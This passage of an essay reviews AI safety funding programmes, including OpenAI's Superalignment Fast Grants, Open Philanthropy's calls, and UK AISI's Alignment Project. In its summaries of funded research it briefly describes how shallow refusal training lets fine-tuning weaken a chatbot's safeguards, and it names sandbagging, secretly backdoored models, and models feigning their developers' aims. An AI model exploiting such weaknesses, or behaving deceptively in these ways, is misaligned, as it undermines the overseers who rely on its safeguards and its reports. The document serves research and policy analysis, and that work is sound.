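Some safety problems are as precise as any on Kirby's list, such as the two matrix problems for which the Alignment Research Center offered a prize in 2023, and questions about which rules a shutdown-friendly agent can satisfy at once. A funder with a problem like this should now try solving it with an AI system before announcing a prize. If the system succeeds, the answer will cost much less than a contest.

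The medallists' objection has less force in AI safety than in mathematics. People prove theorems partly to gain understanding, but someone who needs a reliable off switch mostly wants it to work. They would still need to understand the proof well enough to check whether its assumptions hold for real AI systems. And if a funder wanted the list to train new researchers, as Nanda did, having an AI solve all the beginner problems would not help.

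Precise lists might also bring mathematicians into AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and joined OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him as trying to direct as many people as he can into the field. Mathematicians who follow him will find it easier to start on problems that look like mathematics, but those are also the problems that AI can work on with the least help from them.

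Most of the problems on the safety lists can't be checked this way. No program can confirm that a model is honest, or that a method for detecting sandbagging will work on next year's models. AI can produce plausible papers on these questions very quickly, but people then have to judge them. That was already difficult in mathematics, where only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with code that a computer could check. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, noted that three papers without such code had been withdrawn. A safety funder would have far fewer checked results to rely on.

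Defector's essay suggests that fields which depend on experiments are safer from this than fields which depend on deduction, because their claims are tested against nature. Much of AI safety is experimental, but its experiments run on computers, so AI agents can do many of them without waiting for a laboratory. Deciding which experiment would tell us anything about honesty is harder, and the vague lists leave that out.

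This makes stating problems well more valuable. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a list of unsolved mathematics problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* explains that its main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and programs take so much work to create. A safety funder could similarly pay people to turn one vague entry into several tests and explain what each test would miss. The danger is that researchers, or their AI systems, would then aim at the tests, as entrants did in the first phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

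For problems that are hard to treat this way, philosophy may be a better comparison than mathematics. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) describes philosophy as a profession with no agreed list of important open questions. In some subfields, forceful personalities, entrenched institutions or persistent donors make a question seem important, but philosophers often later regard it as a fashion. A vague safety problem could also come to be seen as a fashion if researchers work on it mainly because a large funder listed it.

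## What did OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants produce?

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on a short list of alignment problems and promised applicants quick decisions. The programme's name, Superalignment Fast Grants, recalls Fast Grants, which funded Covid-19 research in 2020. The organisers of that earlier scheme published a fair amount about its results, but OpenAI has published much less, so most of the evidence about its grants comes from recipients.

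### Fast Grants in the pandemic

The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants in April 2020, about ten days after having the idea. Scientists filled in a form that took less than half an hour, and the organisers promised a decision within 48 hours, whereas the National Institutes of Health usually takes 200 to 600 days. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, according to a notice the medical university UCSF sent to its scientists.

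The organisers described the results in *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, which the investment firm a16z published in 2021. They had expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 in a week. They raised over $50 million and made over 260 grants from more than 6,000 applications. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, which works out at four to eight minutes per application. A project could win if one or two reviewers felt strongly about it. The first grants went out within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks.

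The short application form avoided most of the waste that Gross and Bergstrom found in their model of grant competitions. At half an hour each, 6,000 forms take 3,000 hours to fill in, about a year and a half of one person's work, which is very little for $50 million of research.

About 356 papers had credited the programme by the time of the report. In a survey of recipients, 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The organisers doubted the 64% figure because they thought most of these scientists might well have found the money eventually. They guessed that some quite important work had come about six months sooner. They also said that the grants hadn't changed the timing of the vaccines, and that many grants didn't seem to have led to useful discoveries. Few of the drug trials they funded took place, because university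 ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them.

Fast Grants is a good model for funding research quickly, but not for steering researchers towards a new subject. Only scientists who ran their own research programmes and already worked on Covid-19 could apply, so the grants didn't need to persuade anyone to change subject. a16z reported that 62% of those who answered the survey would work outside their usual field if they could spend their existing funding freely. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but some of the switching cost that Myers measured may come from other funders' rules.

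### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI had formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team ran the grants with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, according to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and the team said it was looking for newcomers.

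Applications closed on February 18, 2024. OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of that deadline, so someone who applied on the first day could wait three months. That is slow compared with the Covid-19 grants but quick for grants of up to $2 million.

OpenAI named three main directions in the call. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of whether a capable model can learn the right behaviour from a less capable supervisor. OpenAI hoped interpretability research would lead to something like a lie detector for AI. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. OpenAI also listed honesty, resistance to attacks, methods of testing models "and more", so the call excluded very little technical alignment research.

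Weak-to-strong generalisation was the most specific of these, and OpenAI's researchers had just introduced it. Burns (2023) explained the idea in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a few days before the launch. People will one day have to supervise models smarter than they are. Researchers can't test that yet, but they can have a small model supervise a large one. In Burns's example, a model about as capable as GPT-2 got a little over 60% of the answers right on a language task. The team then trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including the mistakes, and GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. When they added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions, it got over 80% right.

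Researchers score such experiments by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the ceiling were 90%, the student would have recovered (80 − 60)/(90 − 60), or two thirds, of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have recovered none of it.

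The method worked much less well for training models to judge other models' answers, a task that matters more for alignment. Burns also warned that a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, whereas current models have had no comparable training in imitating weaker models. This is the human simulator from the ELK problem, and encouraging scores on today's models don't rule it out.

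The problem was well chosen for newcomers, though. Burns told the audience that it needed little computing, resembled ordinary machine learning and didn't require a background in alignment. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* came with open code. OpenAI had therefore lowered c in the entry condition before offering any money.

### A prize that became a grant

In the same talk, Burns announced $7 million in grants and over $2 million in prizes for the best follow-up work during the next year. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants.

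The note doesn't explain why OpenAI chose grants over a prize. A prize could have worked, since a computer can calculate the share of the gap recovered. But grants suited graduate students better and let OpenAI support interpretability and oversight too.

According to OpenAI's answers to applicants' questions, grantees only had to email a brief progress update every quarter and make their results public at the end. They would also join an online workspace with other grantees and alignment researchers, and OpenAI planned to arrange office hours with its staff.

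### Who got the money

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of grantees or an evaluation of the programme. The best-known figure for its selectivity is an acceptance rate below 2%. It comes from a winner, the University of Oxford, whose *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives no source for it.

The figure is plausible, but it is hard to work out the number of applicants from it. If awards averaged $200,000, then $10 million would pay for 50 of them, and a rate below 2% would mean more than 2,500 applications. If they averaged $500,000, it would mean more than 1,000. Either way, many people applied, and a university has an obvious reason to publicize how selective a grant was when its researchers receive one.

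The Covid-19 organisers expected to find neglected scientists outside the most prestigious universities, and were surprised that a large share of their grants went to the top twenty. Princeton and Oxford are the two clearest examples of where OpenAI's money went. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but well-known universities can evidently still win grants when the form is short and the invitation is open.

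### What the grantees found

The clearest published result is a paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A Superalignment Fast Grant supported Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, according to the paper's acknowledgements. The paper showed that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests mostly changes the first few tokens, or word fragments, of their answers. A model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening, so little prevents the model from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun one.

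This also helps to explain why harmless changes to a model can make it less safe. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 chat model further training in summarising conversations, and the share of harmful test requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens, the figure was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Google's Gemma stayed at about 2% with either kind of training, so the danger varies from model to model. The researchers also tried training models to recover after a bad start. They presented both remedies as first steps that future attacks might defeat.

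The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It is good work on a problem OpenAI had asked about, but there is only weak evidence that the grant led to it. The paper came out in June 2024, less than four months after applications closed, so much of the research had probably begun before the money arrived. Qi had also co-written a 2023 paper on how further training weakens a model's safeguards, so he wasn't one of the newcomers OpenAI was hoping for. Princeton Engineering's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* lists several other sources of support. The grant may have had more effect on Qi and Panda's later work. Qi went on to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the kind of outcome the sponsors of the ELK and ALTER contests had hoped for.

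The Oxford grant was meant to pay for the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, who studies the internal reasoning of language models. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason at length before they answer. They found patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to behaviors such as expressing doubt or abandoning one approach for another. Adding a pattern while the model was running made the behavior more common, and subtracting it made the behavior less common.

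A second paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), examined what a reasoning model learns that its base model, the simpler model it was built on, doesn't already know. It tested hybrids in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model decides when to push it toward a particular kind of step, such as checking a result. On one set of school maths problems, a base model scored 69.5%, the reasoning model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. On average, hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for reasoning models that had learned by trial and error, but only 11% for those that had learned by copying a stronger model's reasoning. Trial and error seems mainly to teach a model when to use skills it already has. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for the copying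 models could also come from a weakness in their method.

OpenAI's programme shouldn't be credited with this second paper, whose acknowledgements thank MATS, a research training programme, and don't mention OpenAI. The work is also not closely related to the problem of controlling superhuman AI, since its main suggested application is developing reasoning models more efficiently. A student whose research agenda won a safety grant will naturally follow the parts that turn out to be interesting, and a quarterly email won't prevent this.

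Other grantees have presumably published too. The Covid-19 organisers found their 356 papers by searching Google Scholar, and somebody could do the same for OpenAI's programme in an afternoon. The quarterly emails would be a better source, since fifty one-year grants would have produced 200 of them. OpenAI should therefore have had the material for an evaluation, even if it never wrote one.

### When the team disappeared

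The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If OpenAI kept to its timetable, successful applicants had learned of their grants about two months before the team was dissolved.

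At least some of the funding seems to have continued after the team disbanded. Oxford announced its award six months later, in November 2024, and described the research as still to come. It is less clear what happened to the office hours and the online workspace, or who read the quarterly emails. Losing this support would have been harder for people who had just moved into alignment from another field, whom the programme had set out to attract, than for students in good departments.

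Dropping the prizes looks fortunate. Entrants would have been working until about December 2024 in the hope of winning, but the team that cared about their results disappeared in May of that year. OpenAI could still have found judges, but entrants would have had good reason to wonder whether it would. A researcher with a grant already has the money, or at least an agreement, if the funder later changes its mind.

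When the team behind a directed programme disbands, the funder also loses the people who planned to use the results. The Superalignment team had chosen weak-to-strong generalisation because it planned to build on the research. Without that team, the results were useful to OpenAI only if someone else there took up the problem.

Researchers elsewhere took up the problem. EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment on smaller open models and found that student models beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. Its attempts to widen the margin mostly failed. The confidence term that Burns had described helped on 16 of the 21, too few to rule out chance. More recently, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used the problem to test whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. As a human baseline, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on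 it and recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic gave each agent a slightly different starting point so they wouldn't all pursue the same idea, a precaution that might have helped the ELK contest.

EleutherAI names no funder for its experiments, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so the grants probably had little to do with either project. Both could have started from the paper and the open code alone. The problem was clearly stated and had a simple score, and researchers kept working on it after the team that posed it had disbanded.

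### OpenAI's later programmes

OpenAI returned to supporting outside research in April 2026 with the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing and mentors from OpenAI, but no access to its internal systems. Each must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI (2026) listed priority areas ranging from ethics and privacy to the oversight of AI agents, so the fellowship is broader than the 2023 call and less useful for steering research. It also depends more on OpenAI's staff, because mentoring is central to it.

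The Next Web noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported on the company's closure of safety teams. By then, OpenAI had dissolved two more, one in October 2024 and one in February 2026. The timing may be a coincidence, but a fellow who relies on a mentor at OpenAI has reason to worry about reorganisations.

OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project carries less of that risk, because UK AISI's staff run the fund and will still be there if OpenAI reorganises again.

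## What did Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals produce?

Open Philanthropy began inviting proposals on alignment in 2021, two years before OpenAI offered its fast grants. In its three main calls for technical research, it asked for very different things:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alignment of deep learning systems, in four directions | Benchmarks for AI agents | Technical AI safety, in 21 areas |
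| First step for applicants | A project description of 2 to 5 pages | An expression of interest | An expression of interest of 300 words |
| Expected size of grant | Up to $1 million | $300,000 to $3 million | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Money | $16.6 million awarded | $25 million awarded | About $40 million planned |

### 2021: alignment projects

Open Philanthropy invited projects on deep learning systems, which are large neural networks such as language models. The topics were measuring the risks these systems pose, improving the feedback that people give them in training, understanding how they work inside, and making them truthful and honest. Applicants described the steps of a project, what they would learn if it went well, and how that would help keep AI under human control.

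Open Philanthropy advised applicants to spend most of the proposal on the first two points, though it promised to examine the third critically. This made it easier for people from neighbouring fields to apply. A researcher in machine translation could describe an experiment in the usual way and add a page on why it mattered for alignment. The risk was that she would simply add that page to a project she had already planned.

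Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, published the awards in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, which lists 24 recipients, all but two at universities. If the list is complete, the average award was about $690,000. Eight recipients received money for work on truthful and honest AI, seven for human feedback, six for interpretability and only two for measuring risks. The remaining project fell outside the four directions.

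Each grantee had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months and a final report at the end. Two-year grants to 24 people would have produced about 100 reports. But Good Ventures names the researchers and not their projects, so an outsider would have to search the acknowledgements of 24 people's papers to find out what the $16.6 million funded.

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), came closest to a public verdict. He wrote that Open Philanthropy hadn't expanded its technical safety grants sooner partly because it was disappointed with the returns to earlier ones. He didn't mention the 2021 call, and he must have had other spending in mind too. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. Funders seldom criticize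 their own grants, so his judgment is more credible than the good news they usually report.

### 2023: benchmarks for agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In 2023 some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle this disagreement. In a forecasting tournament the year before, worried and sceptical experts had made the same predictions about scores on standard tests. A score that both sides predicted can't change anyone's mind, so a test is more useful if they expect different scores on it.

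Open Philanthropy looked for three properties in a benchmark. The first was construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case agents' likely effect on the world. Tasks from real jobs were therefore better than video games. Second, the hardest tasks should take a human expert at least a few hours, and an agent that could do them should plainly matter to the economy or pose a serious danger. Third, scores should rise on a continuous scale as agents improved, to give people some warning. Open Philanthropy admitted it wasn't sure how to achieve this, because models had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50% on several benchmarks.

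In exchange, Open Philanthropy would accept tests that were expensive to run, needed human graders or contained only ten or twenty tasks. It ruled out ordinary question-and-answer tests, new designs for agents, and tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. The request was much narrower than the one in 2021.

Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024, after making $25 million in grants. Coefficient Giving reports that a companion call, for other research on the effects of language models, led to only $2 million in grants.

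Open Philanthropy made one of the benchmark grants, worth $547,452, to Carnegie Mellon University for Graham Neubig's team to test models on web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) probably describes the result, since the subject matches and the subtitle repeats the name of the request for proposals almost word for word. The team built a simulated software company with its own websites and files, where the agent browses, writes code and messages colleagues played by other language models.

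A script gives the agent partial credit at checkpoints during each task. An agent that passes four of five checkpoints earns more than one that passes none, though their scores would be equal under all-or-nothing scoring. Open Philanthropy had asked for this continuous scale. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested completed 30% of the tasks.

Princeton University received two more grants, $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan and $863,143 for Arvind Narayanan's benchmark of AI research and development. Open Philanthropy also gave Cambridge in America $517,693 for a data science benchmark by Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke. Together with the Carnegie Mellon grant, these come to about $3 million, or 12% of what Open Philanthropy spent on the call.

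### Who uses the benchmarks

Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles that later won a SafeBench prize, is the clearest success. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy but doesn't name the call. The grant probably came from that call, because the paper presents a benchmark for agents and was published the month after the call closed.

Berger reported in March 2025 that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks funded by Open Philanthropy to test whether models could help carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. Anthropic began its cybersecurity testing in February 2025 with Cybench, and says such tests help it design safeguards. That is better evidence of usefulness than exists for most safety research, although it doesn't show that a Cybench score ever changed a decision about a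 model.

The benchmark didn't stay useful for long. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, scored 100% on it less than two years after it came out. Anthropic has since added harder tests that require models to find previously unknown vulnerabilities. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a broader warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to challenge models for years are mastered within months. A benchmark grant could last up to two years, so a team that used all its time might finish a test just as models were about to master it.

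Open Philanthropy had also considered the worry that better tests would speed up AI development, and decided that the benefits were greater. A critic later objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who develop agents themselves. People who build agents know where agents fail, which makes them good at writing tests, but developers can also use a good test to decide what to improve.

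*TheMCPCompany* (2025), a project on giving agents better tools, reused the simulated company from TheAgentCompany because it was closer to real work than other benchmarks and offered many more possible actions. This reuse is a sign of TheAgentCompany's quality, but it also contributed to making agents more capable. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to build office agents anyway, so the added effect was probably small.

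### 2025: stars and daggers

By early 2025 Berger thought that Open Philanthropy had been spending too slowly on technical safety and was now "playing catchup". Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its new call in five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Staff sorted the 21 research areas into five groups. They put a star on their favourites and a dagger on those for which they would set a high bar:

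| Group | A question from it | Starred | Unmarked | Dagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | Can researchers catch a model that someone has secretly trained to misbehave? | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | When would a model pretend to share its developers' aims? | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Transparency | Does looking inside a model help to control it? | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | How likely is a failure too rare to appear in testing? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
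| Alternative approaches | Is there an entirely new way to align AI much smarter than people? | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy advised applicants with a choice of subjects to pick one marked with a star and avoid those marked with a dagger. An applicant could send several 300-word expressions of interest, one for each idea, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer them within two weeks. Those who passed this stage sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision.

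Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could pay for computing alone, a single project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory or a whole organisation. The laboratory grants look like a good way to avoid switching costs. People about to set up a laboratory have to choose a research programme anyway, so a funder doesn't need to compensate them for abandoning one.

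Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. According to the updated *Request for Proposals* (2025), staff kept the form open for three months after the April deadline, mainly for people they had asked to revise and resubmit. They warned that replies would be slower because most of them had moved on to later stages of the work.

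### From a description to a project

Interpretability benchmarks were one of the ten unmarked areas. Researchers often disagree about whether someone has explained how a network works, because they have no agreed way to check. Open Philanthropy (2025) suggested building networks that carry out a known algorithm, then testing which interpretability methods can discover it.

A researcher might start with a program that checks whether the brackets in a line of code balance, as they do in (()) but not in )(. One algorithm keeps a running count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The brackets balance if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. She would build a small network that works this way and keep the algorithm secret. Competing methods would then have to locate the count and each of the two checks inside the network. A method that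 found two of the three would score 67%.

The easiest way to build the network is to force each step into its own component. An earlier benchmark was based on this separation, which lets a researcher find the steps by switching off one component at a time. In a real model, one component often does several jobs, so switching it off disrupts all of them and reveals much less. Open Philanthropy wanted a more realistic benchmark, so it preferred networks with as few restrictions as possible on where each step happens. It also suggested training a single network to carry out many algorithms.

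Greater realism makes the answer less certain, though, because a network with fewer restrictions might learn a shortcut that gives the right outputs without keeping a count. The researcher's answer key would then be wrong, and she would penalise the methods that had correctly found the shortcut. She would spend much of the project dealing with this problem. In 300 words, she could name her algorithms, explain how she would check the answer key and list the methods she wanted to compare, leaving the budget for later.

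Open Philanthropy set standards of evidence for some other areas. Robust unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge, such as facts about virology, from a model. To qualify, applicants had to test their methods against an attacker with full access to the model and some of the deleted facts. For example, an applicant might remove 100 facts and give the attacker 80. If training the model on those 80 also brings back the other 20, the method had only hidden them. Open Philanthropy said that existing methods failed this test completely. It also required applicants proposing practical uses of interpretability to compare their results with those of the best methods that don't look inside the model.

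These standards could be as useful as the grants. Newcomers can learn from them what specialists would accept as progress, which the broader lists of open problems often leave vague. They can also use the standards without applying for money.

### What the totals include

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the call had "helped" technical safety giving to more than triple. The organisation gave $157 million in 2025, through more than 200 grants, compared with $46 million the year before. (A year earlier, he had put the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million.)

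Those totals cover all of the funder's technical safety grants, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the call. Giving rose by $111 million, almost three times the $40 million that Open Philanthropy had planned to spend through the call. It may have spent more than planned, but it was also running a separate call, announced in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, that offered $200,000 to $5 million for better tests of what models can do. Its giving across all fields also grew by more than half in 2025, so technical safety would probably have received more money even without a call.

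The call led Coefficient Giving to change its process so that the technical safety team could approve grants faster, and other teams were considering a similar change.

Research results will take longer. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a two-year grant of $412,500 for making groups of AI agents safer. The researchers plan to collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and use them to train the system that coordinates the agents. That system should then learn rules, such as not leaking private data, even if nobody has written them down. The university doesn't say whether the money came from the call, though the amount and timing fit. It announced the grant in December 2025, so the work probably won't finish until late 2027.

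### Who chooses the problems?

Open Philanthropy said that its 21 areas were biased toward subjects its evaluators knew and weren't a list of the most important ones. Staff gave a similar explanation for the daggers. For entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, they wrote that the topic had failed to make clear progress and that they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones.

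Open Philanthropy expected many current safety techniques to break down once AI became much smarter than people, and it wanted the call to support techniques that wouldn't. Yet a researcher with a completely new idea for such a technique faced a higher bar than one who wanted to extend a recent paper on jailbreaks.

Open Philanthropy starred one theoretical area, on estimating how often a model will do something too rare to see in testing. This area grew out of the Alignment Research Center's work. For new approaches, Open Philanthropy would consider giving planning grants of three or six months, a cheap way to learn more about an idea before committing to it. It also expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas listed in its request for proposals.

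A funder that can't judge a proposal has good reason to be careful with it, because it would otherwise have to rely on the applicant's confidence and reputation. But the staff's lack of expertise doesn't show whether the subject is valuable. A funder can hire other people or ask outsiders to review proposals its own staff can't judge. Hiring was difficult, though. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy had searched for a senior outside expert to lead its technical safety work and failed to find one.

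Outsiders commented on the calls, but mostly after Open Philanthropy had chosen the subjects. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy published a draft of its first call and invited suggestions, but warned that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions. Several researchers also read a draft of the benchmark call, including Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, who had won funding under the 2021 call. Former grantees know the field well, but they are less likely than most people to think the funder has been backing the wrong subjects.

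### The argument over evaluations

In late 2024 a critic spent a few hours sorting the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database and found $28 million for technical safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The critic also found that funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The critic worried that evaluations and benchmarks would give people a very good understanding of how and when dangerous AI systems emerge, but wouldn't stop anyone from building them or lead anyone to act.

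An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that test results can make people more willing to pay for safeguards, by showing what models can do and how quickly they are improving. Anthropic's use of Cybench somewhat supports this. However, Anthropic was already looking for dangerous skills in its models, so its example is weak evidence of whether test results can persuade people who aren't worried yet.

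The staff member also disputed the comparison with earlier years, because the year still had two months to run and the database didn't yet include every grant Open Philanthropy had approved. The critic had sorted most grants by their titles alone and acknowledged that there would be mistakes. Another reader pointed out that a different Open Philanthropy team paid for much of the training of new safety researchers, which the count largely missed.

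The critic had found $28 million of what became $46 million in grants, and about $19 million of that $28 million, or 68%, was for evaluations. Their share for the whole year could have been anywhere from 41%, if none of the missing $18 million went to evaluations, to 80%, if all of it did. Berger reported about $25 million for agent benchmarks out of roughly $50 million, so evaluations probably received at least half of the money. The critic's complaint doesn't depend on whether the share was 50% or 68%.

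The staff member confirmed that many of these grants had come from the benchmark call. Open Philanthropy had a small team and one large technical call open, so the subject of that call had a big effect on what it funded that year. This may explain the emphasis on testing better than a considered judgment that half of all technical safety money should go to evaluations. Most of the 21 areas in 2025 concerned ways of understanding, catching or preventing bad behaviour, which addresses much of the criticism.

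Berger has since warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. The risk may grow as Coefficient Giving turns to larger grants for founders, whom it is now recruiting through Project Tailwind. In a call like the one in 2025, the funder could guard against this by setting aside just a tenth of the money, about $4 million, for proposals that outside reviewers recommend and its own staff don't feel able to judge.

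## What have governments and pooled funds achieved with open calls?

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran the first large open call in AI safety with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy launched its own first call on alignment six years later. Governments, foundations and AI companies have since set up several more calls, often by pooling their money and asking outside experts to help choose the projects.

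### Elon Musk's $10 million

After a January 2015 conference on the future of AI, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute planned to award $6 million of it in a first round. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 teams applied, requesting a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to write full proposals.

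Open Philanthropy's staff read the early applications, decided that $6 million would leave good projects unfunded, and added $1,186,000. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, gives their reasons in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams won about $7 million, or 7% of what all the applicants had asked for.

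The largest grant was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). It went to a new research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*). The other 36 grants averaged about $150,000. One of the smallest, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected it to support a part-time researcher for about a year.

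Musk's money came with the condition that the institute spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This affected the choice of projects, because funding only one-year projects would have used up the first $2 million and left nobody to give the other $4 million to. Open Philanthropy's contribution made it easier to fund short projects, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

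The institute also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Applicants therefore wrote long proposals for small sums, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the two stages. GiveWell suspected this was partly why the winning projects included rather little on deep learning. That looks like a serious gap now, since nearly all leading AI systems use deep learning.

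The results are hard to judge even a decade later. Grantees had to report to the institute once a year, and Open Philanthropy planned to track their publications and write about their progress, but it warned that it didn't expect to know with any confidence whether the projects were succeeding. The most visible results are in people's careers. Paul Christiano, who led one of several projects on how AI systems could learn what humans value, later founded the Alignment Research Center, but he was already writing about alignment in 2015 and would probably have continued without the grant.

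### A federal programme

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, announced *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Proposals were due in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF announced $10.9 million for the first 11 projects, about $1 million each.

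A team at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, then use them to improve the software. Princeton researchers proposed a monitor that watches a robot and steps in before it does something unsafe. Other teams worked on power systems. Only two of the 11 descriptions are clearly about generative AI, one from Harvard and one from UCLA and the University of Illinois.

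Most of these projects belong to an established branch of engineering concerned with making robots, vehicles and control systems reliable. "Learning-enabled systems" is that field's own term, so it isn't surprising that its researchers applied. Myers found the same pattern in biomedicine. Some of the work should still be useful for alignment. For example, a Wisconsin team set out to detect inputs unlike a system's training data, which is close to a problem on the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues. But Open Philanthropy gave the money because of potential risks from advanced AI, and few of the projects seem to have started from that concern.

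### Alignment as a problem for other fields

UK AISI tried to get round this when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with more than £15 million. It was a large sum for the subject. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. (That is a narrower category than technical safety as a whole.)

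The institute's alignment team planned to sketch an argument that some future AI system was safe, look for the steps that nobody could yet justify, and turn those gaps into problems that specialists in other fields could work on without first becoming alignment researchers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) therefore sought people "who may have never considered this topic before". The institute arranged the research agenda by discipline, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* advised readers to go straight to their own.

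Economists can treat alignment as a contract problem. When an employer can't list or watch everything a worker might do, an existing theorem shows that the employer does best by paying the worker a fixed share of the output, provided that nothing the worker can do would cause severe harm. Nobody can assume that about a powerful AI system, so UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asked for the best arrangement when the employer has to trade off the AI's usefulness against the chance of a disaster.

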